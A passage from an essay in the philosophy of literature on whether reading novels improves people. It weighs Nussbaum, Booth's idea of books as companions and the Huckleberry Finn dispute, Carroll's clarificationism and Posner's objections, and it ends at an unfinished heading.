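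Nussbaum's most important point is that novels can make people worse. For every reader who embraces mentally disabled people because of Faulkner or Dickens, she writes, dozens will absorb crude stereotypes of them from other fiction. That ratio is a guess, but she is right about the danger. Readers are also drawn to characters like themselves, and novels tend to focus on particular people and places, which may not encourage equal concern for everyone. Readers therefore need some principles, even rough ones, to choose among books and criticise the ones they love.

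This is a large concession, because it means that a general principle may correct someone's response to a particular character, as well as the other way round. Diamond could add that theories can be just as corrupt. Aristotle's political theory defended slavery, and a reader whose sympathies a good novel had widened might have seen what was wrong with it sooner than one who knew only the argument. Nussbaum's position allows for this, since she thinks readers should test their principles and the books they read against each other. If so, theory is useful for criticizing novels but no more trustworthy than they are.

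### Distant citizens

Nussbaum's worry about equal concern also affected which novels she wrote about. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), a book about the imagination in public life, she moved from fine perception between people who love each other to sympathy for citizens a judge or an official will never meet. Her main example was *Hard Times*. In Gradgrind's school, a teacher asks Sissy Jupe, a girl from a circus family, whether a nation with fifty million pounds is prosperous. She says she can't tell without knowing who has the money and whether any of it is hers, and the teacher marks her wrong.

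Dickens's broad, angry comedy suits this purpose better than James's late style, because readers can see what Sissy has understood without having to catch a half-spoken offer. But this purpose calls for a different ability from Adam's tact, which depended on knowing one person for her whole life. An official who sets a minimum wage has to imagine many lives from a few examples. If a single moving story about a factory worker guides him, he may forget workers in different circumstances. For this reason Nussbaum wanted officials to use the literary imagination alongside rules and economic evidence, not in place of them.

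## Booth on books as companions

In the early 1960s Paul Moses, a young Black assistant professor at the University of Chicago, told his colleagues that he would no longer teach *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Mark Twain's 1884 novel follows Huck, a poor white boy, down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Moses objected to the racial insult that Huck uses throughout, and to the book's assumptions about slavery and how freed people ought to behave towards whites. He called the book bad education and thought Twain's skill made it worse.

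Wayne Booth, who taught in the same department, concluded that Moses didn't know how to read. A guide to Booth's work from the University of Waterloo quotes him on the shoddy education that had left "poor Paul Moses" unable to recognise a classic. Goodheart, reviewing *The Company We Keep* (1988) for the London Review of Books, recounts that the department thought the complaint violated "academic norms of objectivity". Booth later came to think that Moses had made a serious criticism that deserved an answer, though Antczak (1995) notes in *Rhetoric and Pluralism* that he never simply adopted Moses's view of the novel. Booth opened *The Company We Keep* with this story and described the whole book as an effort to discover why the department's response was inadequate.

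Nussbaum's argument about form partly supports Moses. If a style can convey a truth about how to live, it can also convey a falsehood, which may be harder to spot when the style is graceful. Nussbaum wanted readers to protect themselves with principles, while Booth looked for protection in the way people get to know one another.

### The implied author

For Booth, a reader who judges a book's company is judging its *implied author*, meaning the character and values that the reader infers from the book, not the person who wrote it. Booth made the term standard among critics with *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961).

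Huck tells his own story, and he believes what the adults around him believe, that anyone who helps a slave escape is a thief and a sinner. The reader soon gathers that whoever arranged the story disagrees with Huck about this and likes him for acting against his beliefs. That person is the implied author. He isn't Huck, and he isn't quite Samuel Clemens, the man who wrote as Mark Twain, because Clemens had moods, debts and opinions that left no trace in the novel.

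The gap between a writer and an implied author can be wide. In *Hypocrisy about Hypocrisy*, a lecture from 2000, Booth discusses Robert Frost's poem "A Time to Talk". A farmer sees a friend slow his horse on the road, sticks his hoe in the ground and goes over to the wall for a visit. The implied author shares the farmer's liking for a chat, but he also cares about verse, and he has saved a rhyme for "What is it?" until the last line. Booth would love to have this implied author as a neighbour. Some biographers, however, describe Frost as petty, vindictive and cruel to his family, and Booth says he might turn down lunch with that man. He adds that such details make him admire the poet slightly more, because Frost managed to create a better person than himself.

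Not everyone accepts Booth's idea of an implied author. *Three Dimensions of Intimacy in Literary Reading* cites Holliday's argument that readers feel close to the actual author. He is probably right about many readers. People who love Frost's poems are often upset to learn how he treated his wife and children, which would be odd if they had never felt close to him. But Booth's term lets them say what they loved and why they needn't give it up.

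### Friends for pleasure, use and goodness

Booth thought critics had neglected the old comparison of books to friends. He preferred it to the then-fashionable comparisons to codes, mazes and webs because it leads readers to ask whether a book wishes them well, as they might ask about a friend.

Booth took his account of friendship from Aristotle, who distinguished three kinds. Friends for use want to get something done together, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle on Friendship* (2023) gives coworkers and teammates as examples. Friends for pleasure enjoy each other's company over a meal or a game. Friends for goodness love each other's character and wish each other well for the other's own sake. Aristotle thought this last kind of friendship was rare but lasting.

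Booth did not object to people reading a cookery book for its usefulness or a detective story for pleasure. He thought the fullest friendship also offers "shared aspirations and loves", which make the time together worth having for its own sake. An implied author can be an unusually good friend of this kind, because the writer has left out his own dull days and weak moments.

Booth therefore asked the questions about storytellers that a cautious person might ask about a new acquaintance. Should I believe this narrator? Am I willing to be the kind of person he is asking me to be? Does he wish me well, or will he be the only one to profit if I join him? Booth said that some friends do our souls a great deal of good although they are immoral by many standards, so he didn't require authors to be respectable.

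Booth also compared literary friendships on seven scales: how much authors offer, how far they treat readers as equals, how intimate or reserved they are, how intensely they engage readers, how tightly the work holds together, how foreign its world is, and how wide a range it covers. A good detective story is very coherent but not at all intimate. In *Middlemarch*, George Eliot confides in her readers constantly, though more as a teacher than as an equal.

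One reviewer of *The Company We Keep* observed that Booth's ideal on these scales was usually the mean between the extremes, and complained that so many categories leave the reader lost. The complaint is fair if the scales are meant for ranking books, since adding up seven scores would not settle whether Moses was right. The scales are more useful as a reminder that a friendship with a book can be excellent in one respect and poor in another. Booth held, for instance, that how foreign a book's world is matters less than how much readers learn from it about dealing with strangers.

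### Patterns of desire

Booth begins his explanation of how a book could change anyone with the way stories make people want things. As he put it, "I am made to want something that I do not yet have enough of." Someone halfway through a thriller wants the detective to catch the killer and dreads the next footstep on the stairs. She has these feelings because she followed the story, not because anyone argued her into them.

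Booth granted that readers hold part of themselves back. They know the killer doesn't exist, and they may weep over a death while knowing nobody died. But their tears are real, and Booth argued that their desires are too. A reader can't follow a revenge story as its author intends without some wish to see blood. She spends several hours practising that wish, and Booth thought some of the practice stays with her.

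*Huckleberry Finn* contains two conflicting patterns of desire. In chapter 31 Huck, afraid for his soul, writes to Jim's owner to tell her where Jim is. Then he remembers their time on the raft, and how Jim used to stand Huck's watch as well as his own so that Huck could sleep. He tears up the letter and decides to go to hell. By now nearly every reader wants Jim to be free and wants Huck to disobey his conscience. Booth called this one of literature's great confrontations between misguided principle and lived experience. It resembles what Nussbaum meant by the priority of the particular, except that Huck goes on believing in the rule he breaks.

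In the last chapters some farmers are holding Jim in a hut, and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer takes charge of the escape. The boys could get Jim out in a night. Tom instead draws it out for about three weeks, filling the hut with rats, snakes and spiders and having Jim keep a journal on a shirt in his own blood, because prisoners in adventure stories do such things. Huck goes along with the scheme. Tom has known all along that Jim is already free under his owner's will. Readers who accept Twain's invitation now want the next prank more than they want Jim's freedom. The Living Handbook of Narratology treats the ending as both a moral and an artistic flaw. The Huck who was willing to go to hell for Jim wouldn't help Tom use him as a plaything, and Twain gives no sign of disapproving.

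This makes Moses's complaint more precise. A defender of the novel can point out that nobody finishes it thinking well of slavery. Moses could answer that readers have spent some ten chapters enjoying a Black man's patience under humiliation, and that Jim is delighted when Tom then gives him forty dollars for being such a good prisoner.

### Pretending to be better

If bad company can do harm in this way, good company might help, and Booth thought it did so partly through pretence. In the lecture he describes limping into the university library with a painful knee, seeing a scholar he admired, and walking over to him smiling, without the limp. The Greek word behind "hypocrisy" meant acting a part, and Booth used *hypocrisy upward* to mean pretending to be better than one is, as Frost did in creating the man behind his poems. Readers do something similar when they try to be as patient or generous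 as the implied author takes them to be. In *The Company We Keep* Booth said that faking characters is one of the main ways people build their own. Aristotle similarly held that people become brave by doing brave things.

Readers can also reflect on what a book has made them want. After a week of sharing Dorothea Brooke's desire in *Middlemarch* to do some good in the world, a reader may notice that in her own life she mostly wants a bigger kitchen, and wish that she didn't. Philosophers call this a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Booth thought the best literary friends leave us wanting better desires, and he held readers responsible for deciding which new desires to keep.

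Frost is an awkward case for this theory. For decades he wrote as a kind and patient neighbour, but if the harsher biographers are right, his family saw little of that man. Booth replied that the poet was in one sense the more real Frost. A better answer would be that people improve at what they practise. Frost practised imagining kindness and putting it into verse, and neither required him to be kind to a tired child at supper. Readers are in the same position, or a worse one, since they don't have to write the poem. Pretence probably turns into character only when people keep it up when doing so is hard, as Booth did with his knee.

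### Coduction

Readers therefore need some way of choosing their company. Booth named it *coduction*, from the Latin for "together" and "to lead".

A reader first reads the book and lets the story affect her, because she can't judge what it offers until she has understood it. She compares the experience with that of reading other books of the same general kind and reaches a verdict, perhaps that this is one of the weaker ones. She then tells other readers her verdict and her reasons, and asks how their verdicts compare. They will have noticed things she missed, so she goes back to the book. She may change her mind then, or after later conversations.

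In his final chapter, Booth sets out the objections of two critics of *Huckleberry Finn*, Julius Lester and Rhett Jones, who condemn the book for making Jim pathetic and for the cruelty of its ending. He then looks for the most generous answers. One is that Twain meant readers to see that Huck's moral vision, though deep, is badly flawed. Another is that the mock escape represents what the country did to freed slaves after Reconstruction collapsed. Booth rejects both defences because most readers would never work so hard to find them. He still credits Twain with opening a permanent conversation about racism, but he finds "a distressing disparity" between the force of his objections and his continuing love for the book.

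Judging a book by a code takes much less time. In Antczak's collection, Monica Johnstone tries this on *Querelle*, Jean Genet's novel about a sailor who murders, steals and betrays. The code requires a speaker to seek agreement with his listeners and treat them as equals. Genet breaks every rule on purpose, so he fails, and the critic learns almost nothing about the novel. Johnstone then asks Booth's questions instead. She notices how the narrator's "we" makes an accomplice of anyone who reads on. She concludes that Genet means her no good but is still useful, because reading him helps her notice values in more congenial authors that she would otherwise miss.

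Coduction also differs from private taste, about which a reader can hardly be wrong, because it requires her to give reasons, and these may turn out to be bad. Booth didn't always meet this standard himself. He once found D. H. Lawrence repellent and later wrote that "Lawrence has won me", but the reviewer who disliked his categories objects that he never makes clear what changed his mind.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on who takes part. Moses's colleagues presumably talked his complaint over, and they agreed that he couldn't read. Booth's definition refers to "more or less qualified observers", and the University of Waterloo's guide reasonably asks who decides which observers are qualified. Conversation can correct a group's blindness only if the group listens to someone who doesn't share it, and Booth took about twenty-five years to publish his second thoughts. But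 a fixed rule wouldn't have served Moses any better, since the department already had one about objectivity and used it to dismiss his complaint.

### A friend who can't answer

Aristotle would not have called a book a friend. He held that friends must wish each other well and know that they do, so he did not count people as friends if they merely felt goodwill towards someone they had never seen. Twain, who died in 1910, could not have felt even goodwill towards Moses.

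Booth could reply that his comparison needs only an offer and a response. But the lack of reciprocity also matters because a living friend can say "that isn't what I meant", and a book can't. Booth conceded that readers partly create the friend they are judging, and a reader who has imagined a cosier Twain than the text supports may read every page in that light. She is then like M, the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, who is thinking about a daughter-in-law who has emigrated. Other readers have to contradict her, which gives them a larger part in the friendship than Booth's comparison suggests.

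Some readers also refuse the role the author offers them. Booth said that nobody who reads a compelling story for its own sake ever avoids such roles completely, and that if we can no longer succumb to any character, we are "dead on our feet". But Moses did refuse, and he may have had little choice. To enjoy Tom's pranks, a reader has to forget for a while that Jim could be her own great-grandfather. Booth advised opening ourselves even to books that look dangerous, and dropping them later if they prove harmful, because he thought shutting other people out was a worse vice. That advice is much easier for a white professor to follow than it was for Moses. Booth nearly granted this when he added that the right course depends on who "we" are and on the moment.

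Nussbaum worried that readers have too little power to refuse a book's company. In "Reading for Life", her review of *The Company We Keep*, she suggested that friendship is too calm and too voluntary to describe absorption in a novel, which is closer to falling in love. Her title comes from *David Copperfield*. David, whose stepfather bullies him, finds his dead father's novels, including *Tom Jones*, in a little room upstairs. He sits on his bed "reading as if for life", without stopping to ask whether the novelists wish him well.

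Booth's own language supports Nussbaum. People succumb to lovers more often than to friends, and his final verdict on *Huckleberry Finn* reads like a description of a former lover. If Nussbaum is right, readers can't do much of Booth's questioning in the middle of a book, when it would protect them most, but they can do it when choosing what to read and when deciding whether to go back. David's case suggests that reading without much questioning may be less dangerous than it sounds, because even a reader as absorbed as he is takes only part of what the author offers. He says he was Tom Jones for a week, but "a child's Tom Jones, a harmless creature", because he had left out everything about Fielding's hero that a small boy couldn't use.

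### The whole character

Murdoch and Nussbaum were mainly interested in how reading might help people to see one another. Booth's subject was the reader's *ethos*, or whole character, which includes her courage, sense of humour and hopes as well as what she notices. He wrote that every story gives practice in reading "moral qualities from potentially misleading signs", as Anna did with the late laugh at the office lunch. But a reader who follows Huck until he tears up the letter may come away braver but no more perceptive.

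Such a broad claim is hard to test, since almost any lasting change in a reader would seem to confirm it. According to Donley, Booth also thought there could be no control group, because nobody has lived without stories. That exaggerates the problem, since researchers can compare people who have read different stories.

Booth partly avoided the question of whether books make us better or worse in the long run by asking what kind of company a book offers while we read it. An evening in generous company is good even if it leaves us no kinder the next morning, so this part of his view survives Posner's attack on the idea that literature improves people. But Moses was complaining about what the novel did to his students, and Booth couldn't take that complaint seriously without assuming that some of the effect lasted beyond the class.

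Once he assumed this, he had to expect harm as readily as benefit, because readers take on cruel wishes in the same way as generous ones. He thought the worst damage came when people sank into an "unrelieved hot bath" of one kind of story, such as stories of racial superiority. This fits his account of desire, since a person who has practised only one set of wishes has nothing to compare them with. The account presupposes a reader who wants things, so it is doubtful that a language model could keep company with a book. For human readers, Booth's account makes "read more novels" poor advice unless they are told which ones and have people like Moses to argue with about them.

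## What exactly the reader is said to acquire

Ruth has just finished chapter 29 of *Middlemarch*, in which George Eliot turns from Dorothea to her husband, Casaubon, and describes the marriage from his side. Murdoch, Nussbaum and Booth would all say that Ruth has benefited from the chapter. They differ over what she has gained, and each describes it in more than one way. It could be any of six things, and a person may have some of them without the others.

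### Six possible gains

Ruth may have learned a *true statement* about life, for example that cold people are often frightened. She could pass it on in a sentence to someone who has never read the book.

The reader may have gained a new *concept*, or a more precise word for something she used to lump together with other things. Where she would once have called Casaubon proud, she can now tell pride from the dread of being found out, and can apply the distinction to people outside George Eliot's *Middlemarch*.

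The reader's *skill* in picking out what matters may have improved. This skill is perceptiveness itself, and it shows in new situations where nobody tells her what to look for. She may have it without being able to explain how she does it.

The reader may also become more inclined to care about what she sees. When a pompous colleague loses his place in a speech, she may want to help him find it, though she would once have enjoyed his embarrassment.

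Her habits of *desire* may have changed. These concern what she wants from life in general, whereas care is a response to a particular person. She might want admiration less after seeing Casaubon suffer from the lack of it.

Perhaps the reader acquires nothing lasting, and the gain is the act of attentive reading itself. Ruth forgets the chapter within a month, but for half an hour she looked justly at a man she had despised, and on this view that was good in itself.

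The table gives each author's position on each gain, with a text that supports it. "Allows" means that the author's view leaves room for the gain but does not emphasize it. Katsafanas collects Murdoch's remarks on love, and the University of Waterloo's *Works by and about Booth* collects Booth's statements. Nussbaum's statements come from her 2003 article, her 1989 review of Booth (*Reading for Life*), a passage of *Love's Knowledge* quoted in Taylor's *Art, Education, and Witness* (2009), and her 1998 reply to Posner, quoted at length in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art*.

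| Possible gain | Murdoch | Nussbaum | Booth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | Allows: a novel can reveal "that other people exist" | Asserts: a certain narrative style can "adequately state certain important truths about the world" | Denies that readers seek them: readers want a whole pattern of desires and rewards, not separate propositions or themes |
| Concepts | Asserts: *Against Dryness* looks to literature for a new moral vocabulary | Allows: people need general words to understand a particular case | Allows: "all narrative is metaphorical", and a metaphor adds to a reader's idea of a thing |
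| Skill | Asserts: literature is "an education in how to picture and understand human situations" | Asserts: readers of James are "developing and exercising moral faculties of perception and emotion" | Asserts: every story gives practice in judging character from misleading signs |
| Care | Asserts: art and morals have the same essence, which is love | Allows: empathy is "not sufficient to motivate good action" | Asserts: the best authors "rebuke my insensitivities" |
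| Desire | Allows: partly refined love is "the energy and passion of the soul in its search for Good" | Asserts of *David Copperfield*: readers change "in the very shape of their desire and wonder" | Asserts: authors mould readers into "patterns of longing and fulfillment" |
| The act itself | Asserts: art does improve us, but this is "accidental" | Asserts: "the reader's acts are valuable sorts of moral activity" | Asserts: what matters is the company a book offers today, not whether it makes us virtuous tomorrow |

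Murdoch, Nussbaum and Booth all say outright that readers gain a skill and that reading is good in itself. They agree this fully on no other point. Booth's denial about true statements follows from his interest in what stories make readers want.

All three think that reading has some lasting effect. In *Reading for Life* Nussbaum wrote that the books people care for also change them "in countless later ways more difficult to discern", and Booth spoke of an "efferent effect", a carry-over from stories into behaviour. In a chapter for *The Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Literature*, James Harold reports a purer version of the view, which holds that someone who treats a novel as a source of learning isn't treating it as literature at all. Murdoch came close to this when she denied that art is a kind of moral instruction.

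### Four test cases

Helen teaches Henry James at a university, and she has noticed things in Maggie Verver's silences that other critics missed for decades. At supper her son says he doesn't mind that he wasn't chosen for the school play, and she asks him to pass the salt without noticing that he is disappointed.

Helen has the concepts, the hours of attentive reading and, at least on the page, the skill. What she lacks depends on why she asked for the salt. If she could describe the next day exactly how her son's voice dropped, she noticed it but didn't care enough to respond. If she would be surprised to learn that he was upset, her skill works only on books, and the premise that it carries over to life is false in her case.

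Murdoch would probably suspect that Helen reads to outdo other critics, and so is thinking about herself even while she reads. Posner raised a similar case against Nussbaum, pointing out that English professors are no more moral than anyone else. Nussbaum replied that she and Booth were describing what happens "during the time of reading", and had never claimed that this part of a life always dominates the rest. She added that novels do readers good only if they read with immersion and not as a painful duty. Booth could say that Helen keeps excellent company, but only while she reads. These answers are consistent, but they leave a modest claim. Nussbaum expects a good novel to have a good influence "other things equal", and other things in Helen's home life may counteract that influence.

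Joseph is a hospital porter who has never read a novel. While wheeling a man to the operating theatre, he notices that the man keeps joking but has asked the time twice, so he slows down and asks about the man's dog. Joseph has the skill, the care, and concepts he picked up from talking to people, but he has none of the gains that consist in reading itself.

Murdoch, Nussbaum and Booth can all accept that someone like Joseph could exist. Murdoch allowed for a virtuous peasant, and Nussbaum makes claims only for a few novels, without saying that nothing else could do the same. Booth would doubt that Joseph has gone without stories, since patients have told him hundreds. That is probably true, but it makes Booth's claim one about stories in general, including those told in conversation. Joseph's case also gives some support to Posner, who sees no reason to think literature a more direct way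 to learn about people than dealing with them. A defender of novels can answer that Joseph meets frightened patients but seldom sees how they treat their wives, while a reader of *Middlemarch* follows a marriage from both sides.

Victor befriends lonely widows and steals their savings. He notices that one of them still sets out two cups and changes the subject whenever her son comes up, and he knows which of these to mention and when. His skill and concepts are superb, but he doesn't care about her at all, and his desires are vicious.

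Victor is hardest for Murdoch to explain, because she thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that grasping moral reality moves people to act. She would have to say that he, like Julius King in her own novel, doesn't fully see that the widow is real. Nussbaum's reply to Posner contains a simpler explanation. She says empathy tends to go with compassion in people whose early education taught them concern for others, and Victor's may not have. But given her theory of emotion, she might also say that he hasn't fully taken in what the widow's loneliness means. Booth would look at what Victor wants. He advised readers to ask whether a would-be friend is really a seducer, an exploiter or a quack therapist, and Victor is partly all three.

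If Victor had learned his skill from novels, reading would have made him more perceptive in life, yet he would still live very badly. So the last step of the argument for novels, from noticing what matters to living well, works only for readers who care about what they notice, whether they learned to care from novels or from their parents.

Daniel often says he learned from *Middlemarch* that even the dullest person has an inner life as vivid as one's own. He said it at a party while looking over a dull man's shoulder for someone better to talk to. He took a true statement from the novel but didn't learn to pay attention to dull people.

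Murdoch, Nussbaum and Booth would all be unimpressed by what Daniel has learned, for different reasons. Murdoch distinguished understanding a concept in depth from merely "switching on to some given impersonal network", which means using the word as everyone else does. Daniel has done the latter. Nussbaum, following James, held that moral knowledge is not "simply intellectual grasp of propositions". Booth would say that Daniel has taken a theme from the novel but not the desires that George Eliot tried to give him.

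### Carroll on refining what readers know

Daniel also illustrates an old complaint about learning from fiction. In Ian McEwan's novel *Saturday* (2005), a surgeon works his way through *Anna Karenina* and *Madame Bovary* and wonders what he has learned, apart from the fact that adultery is understandable but wrong. *Reflective Equilibrium, Art and Moral Knowledge* (Baccarini 2010) calls this the banality argument. If the lesson of *Crime and Punishment* is that murder is wrong, readers knew it before they started, and they had to know it to follow the story.

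The American philosopher Noël Carroll accepts much of this complaint and builds his own account on it. In his 1998 essay *Art, Narrative, and Moral Understanding*, he argues that stories mostly help readers understand the moral beliefs they already have, rather than giving them new ones, a view he calls *clarificationism*. He defines understanding as "the activity of refining what we already know", which includes seeing how one belief bears on another and applying a principle to the right cases. Daniel can't apply the lesson of *Middlemarch*, so on Carroll's account he knows it without understanding it.

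Baccarini describes several ways Carroll thinks clarification works. A story may bring together beliefs that someone has kept apart. For example, a white spectator of Lorraine Hansberry's play *A Raisin in the Sun* may believe that every family should be free to better itself, and also feel uneasy about Black neighbours. The play, about a Black family trying to move into a white neighbourhood, makes this conflict hard to ignore. A story may also lead readers to classify something familiar in a new way. In Anne Richardson Roiphe's novel *Up the Sandbox*, a housewife's fantasies alternate with her ordinary days, so that readers compare her life with her husband's and come to see what had looked normal as unjust.

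A story may also supply a counterexample. The hero of the film *The Third Man* discovers that his old friend sells diluted penicillin, and viewers who thought one must always help a friend realize they don't believe that. Or an author may juxtapose characters who have a virtue in different degrees, an arrangement Carroll calls a "wheel of virtue". In E. M. Forster's *Howards End*, the Schlegels have imagination and the Wilcoxes are practical, and comparing them helps readers better understand each virtue and what it lacks without the other.

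If Carroll is right, Nussbaum can still be right that novels train perception. Taylor, who calls Nussbaum's position "cultivationism", treats the two accounts as closely related. In a 2000 survey that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Carroll includes "finer perceptual discrimination" among the powers that art may hone. A person who gets better at applying what she knows will also notice more, because she has more occasions to see that it applies.

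Nussbaum's claim that only a certain style can adequately state certain truths is harder to defend. If Ruth already half knew that cold people are often frightened, George Eliot didn't tell her anything she could have learned only from a novel. Taylor is not confident that Nussbaum adequately defends this claim, and prefers to say that narratives help to communicate such truths and bring readers into "more productive relationships to them". Nussbaum could answer that she meant taking in a truth, which is different from being told it. But then her claim is about how readers hold a truth they may already know, which is close to what Carroll says.

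Nussbaum's thesis of the priority of the particular, that a concrete case can correct a general rule, can hold even if readers only refine their existing beliefs. It too looks vulnerable, because refining beliefs doesn't seem to include finding out that one of them is false, but Baccarini shows that it can. The film *Born on the Fourth of July*, about the Vietnam veteran Ron Kovic, may lead a viewer to give up the rule that a patriot supports his country whenever it calls on him, and to think instead that a patriot cares whether his country acts well. Carroll can still call this clarification, since the viewer relied on other things he believed about his country, and Nussbaum has no reason to object.

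Baccarini also argues against hoping for anything more dramatic than clarification. He takes two examples from the philosopher Christopher Cowley. In one, a vegetarian who has run out of arguments takes a meat-eater to a slaughterhouse, hoping that he will see animals differently. In the other, a doctor with strong humanitarian ideals goes to work among ethnic minorities, is disappointed in his patients and begins to see them as a racist would. The meat-eater and the doctor have both had a powerful experience that changed how they see the world, so neither its power nor its novelty can show which of them now sees better. The doctor has to check his new impression against other things he knows, such as the social causes of what he observed, and consider whether he is hurt because nobody thanked him. A reader shaken by a novel should do the same. This fits Nussbaum's view that readers should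 test novels and principles against each other.

Clarification may also refine readers' prejudices, a drawback that Carroll's examples don't bring out. In James's novel *What Maisie Knew*, Maisie sees a "brown" lady as a sort of monkey. Taylor complains that James does nothing to complicate this perception and that Nussbaum passes over it. A reader who shares the perception will find nothing in the passage to correct it. Taylor therefore wants moral education to include a gain that isn't among the six, a lasting suspicion of one's own immediate reactions. Murdoch's M, the mother-in-law, showed this suspicion when she admitted that she might be snobbish. Nussbaum says too little about it, though her demand that readers criticise the books they love is a step towards it.

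Carroll compares stories to philosophers' thought experiments, but if a story works as a counterexample, a paragraph about diluted penicillin might do as well as a film. Milligan (2019), in *Thought Experiments and Novels*, admits that it is hard to say exactly what people can learn from novels but not from thought experiments. People may be able to learn the same true statements from both. But the film clearly differs from the paragraph as a way to learn the skill, because the paragraph's writer has already picked out the penicillin for the reader, while the viewer has to revise his idea of an old friendship as the evidence comes in.

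Carroll is probably right about most adult readers, but he is less convincing about young ones. A fourteen-year-old reading about the Casaubons may have no beliefs about disappointment in middle age to clarify, and may be learning about it for the first time.

*Clarifying Moral Understanding* (2023), a chapter that develops Carroll's idea of clarification for films and television, adds that stories can recalibrate viewers' emotions as well as clarify their beliefs. It treats moral understanding as including a grasp of why something is true, and notes that such understanding often has a strong connection to motivation. If so, a reader who came to understand Daniel's sentence would be more likely to turn round and talk to the dull man. Victor's case is a reason not to claim more than "often".

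### Knowing what something is like

On another account, which Carroll also describes, fiction gives readers knowledge of what an experience is like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example. Someone can tell you that the roads in Mumbai are overcrowded, or can describe an hour in the traffic so well that you get a sense of what the congestion is like. Carroll thinks the second kind of knowledge matters especially in moral reasoning, because people choosing between courses of action have to imagine how each would turn out. A son deciding whether to move his father into a care home needs to imagine what living there would be like, as well as know facts such as the staffing ratio.

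This knowledge differs from knowing a true statement, since Ruth couldn't write it on a postcard. It also differs from the skill of noticing what other people feel. A woman may know exactly what stage fright is like and still fail to spot it in a colleague who hides it well. Nor does the knowledge guarantee care, since Victor may know better than anyone what loneliness is like and still not care about someone who is lonely.

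It is less clear that novels can provide it. Baccarini discusses the objection that a novelist offers no evidence. J. M. Coetzee's *Disgrace* describes South Africa after apartheid, but Coetzee doesn't support the description as a historian would have to. The philosopher James Young answers that readers can test a novelist's perspective against their own past experience, and look for more experience if they need it. That works well for roads in Mumbai but less well for grief. A widow can tell whether a novelist has described bereavement truly, but she already knows what it is like, and a reader who doesn't know can't check.

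Readers can partly overcome this difficulty. Most have lost something, and can use smaller losses to imagine a greater one. They can also ask a widow whether the novelist got it right, as Booth would have advised. The understanding they gain this way is partial, and they may easily overrate it. For example, a man who tells a bereaved friend "I know just how you feel" because he has read *In Search of Lost Time* is overestimating what the novel taught him.

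### Evidence for each gain

The simplest gain to test is a true belief. A researcher can ask Ruth what she now believes and whether she believed it before reading the novel. But the novel can't show that the belief is true, so somebody has to check it against other sources.

Testing whether a reader has acquired a concept or a skill requires a task. For a concept, a researcher could describe people the reader hasn't met and ask her which of them are proud and which are afraid of being found out. The researcher would have to compare her answers with those of good judges because, as with "cruel", there may be no neutral test that sorts the cases correctly.

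A test of the skill mustn't use a *pre-highlighted case*, meaning a story whose wording already picks out the morally important features, as the word "humiliates" would in a description of the office lunch. The test also has to count false alarms. Suppose five of ten lunch scenes contain a humiliation and the other five contain only friendly teasing. Someone who reports a humiliation in all ten finds every real one but hasn't distinguished humiliation from teasing. Someone who finds four of the five and wrongly reports one of the teasing scenes is far more perceptive. Since Helen would do brilliantly on written scenes, a test of whether the skill carries over has to use live people, or at least film.

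No such task can measure care. Daniel would get full marks on a questionnaire about the inner lives of dull people. Victor would pass a short test of behaviour, because for the first six weeks he is the most considerate friend the widow has ever had. The evidence would have to come from conduct over a long time, including occasions when kindness is inconvenient and nobody is watching. The same is true of desire. If *Middlemarch* has made Ruth want admiration less, this should show in the jobs she applies for and in how she reacts when a colleague gets the credit. Researchers would also need to know what she wanted beforehand, because people who already wish to be useful may be more likely to finish *Middlemarch*.

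No later effect could confirm or refute the value of the act of attention itself. Suppose a man spends an evening reading *King Lear* with his whole attention and dies in his sleep. Anyone who thinks reading is good only for its effects has to say that, apart from any pleasure he took in it, the evening was worth no more than one spent staring at the wall. Most people would find that hard to accept, and their reluctance is relevant evidence. Observation can still establish whether he was attending to Lear rather than thinking about his own fine sensibility. But a study that found readers no kinder a year later wouldn't refute this part of what Murdoch, Nussbaum and Booth believed.

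## Whether human readers do acquire it

If perceptiveness exercised in reading carries over to life, as the fourth premise says, reading good novels should make people notice more at an office lunch. In *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997), Posner argued that what we know about well-read people makes this hard to believe. Germany had a reputation as the most cultured nation in the world, and many cultured Germans willingly served the Kaiser and later Hitler. Oliver Wendell Holmes was probably the best-read judge in the US Supreme Court's history, yet in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) he upheld the compulsory sterilisation of a young woman named Carrie Buck, writing that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

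The German example is mainly about conduct. A civil servant may have seen exactly what was happening to his Jewish neighbours and done nothing because he was frightened or indifferent. Holmes is more relevant to the fourth premise, because he treated Buck as a specimen of a type. Historians have since concluded that her intelligence was normal. But nobody knows how Holmes would have judged if he had read less. Finding out whether reading helps requires comparing readers with similar people who haven't read the same things.

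Posner also objected that the classics are full of slavery, antisemitism, misogyny and torture, often with the author's apparent approval. He thought Nussbaum avoided this problem by choosing novels that share her views. To teach sympathy across racial lines, she chose Richard Wright's *Native Son* (1940), about a young Black man in Chicago who kills a white woman, rather than *Othello*. Posner considered *Othello* incomparably better but too full of its period's prejudices to serve her purpose.

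Nussbaum replied in "Exactly and Responsibly" (1998) that she had never made claims for literature in general. Singleton quotes her as saying that Aristotle's view needs works "of a very specific type", mainly James's late novels. Feijóo adds in *Una defensa débil del proyecto filosófico-literario de Martha Nussbaum* (2023) that Nussbaum kept this claim separate from her case in *Poetic Justice* for certain other novels.

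This answers the complaint about the classics, since Nussbaum can admit that the *Iliad* approves of slavery. It only partly answers the complaint about selection. Nussbaum can reasonably recommend some novels and not others, but she chose hers because she found them wise, which isn't evidence that they make other people more perceptive.

Posner also doubted that *The Golden Bowl* could guide anyone, because readers can reasonably side with the adulterous lovers against the rich Ververs. Nussbaum answered that good choices depend too much on the people involved and their history for readers to take a simple lesson about marriage from Maggie Verver. That is a good reply, because readers can learn from the novel without agreeing on whom to side with, just as two chess players may learn a lot from the same difficult position while disagreeing about the best move.

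Her answer to the example of well-read wrongdoers was weaker. She said that novels have a good influence only when other things are equal, which is compatible with what happened in Germany but also with almost any other outcome.

Posner conceded more about perceptiveness, though, than his title suggests. He accepted that literature is one way to understand kinds of people we are unlikely to meet, and he warned that readers may use this understanding to manipulate the naive and the generous. Novels can't make someone a better manipulator unless what she learns from them works on real people. So Posner seems to have accepted something like the fourth premise and mainly denied that this understanding makes readers good. Feijóo finds a related inconsistency in Posner, who called the moral side of literature "almost sheer distraction" but allowed that literature can illuminate ethical matters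 in a broad sense.

### The eyes test

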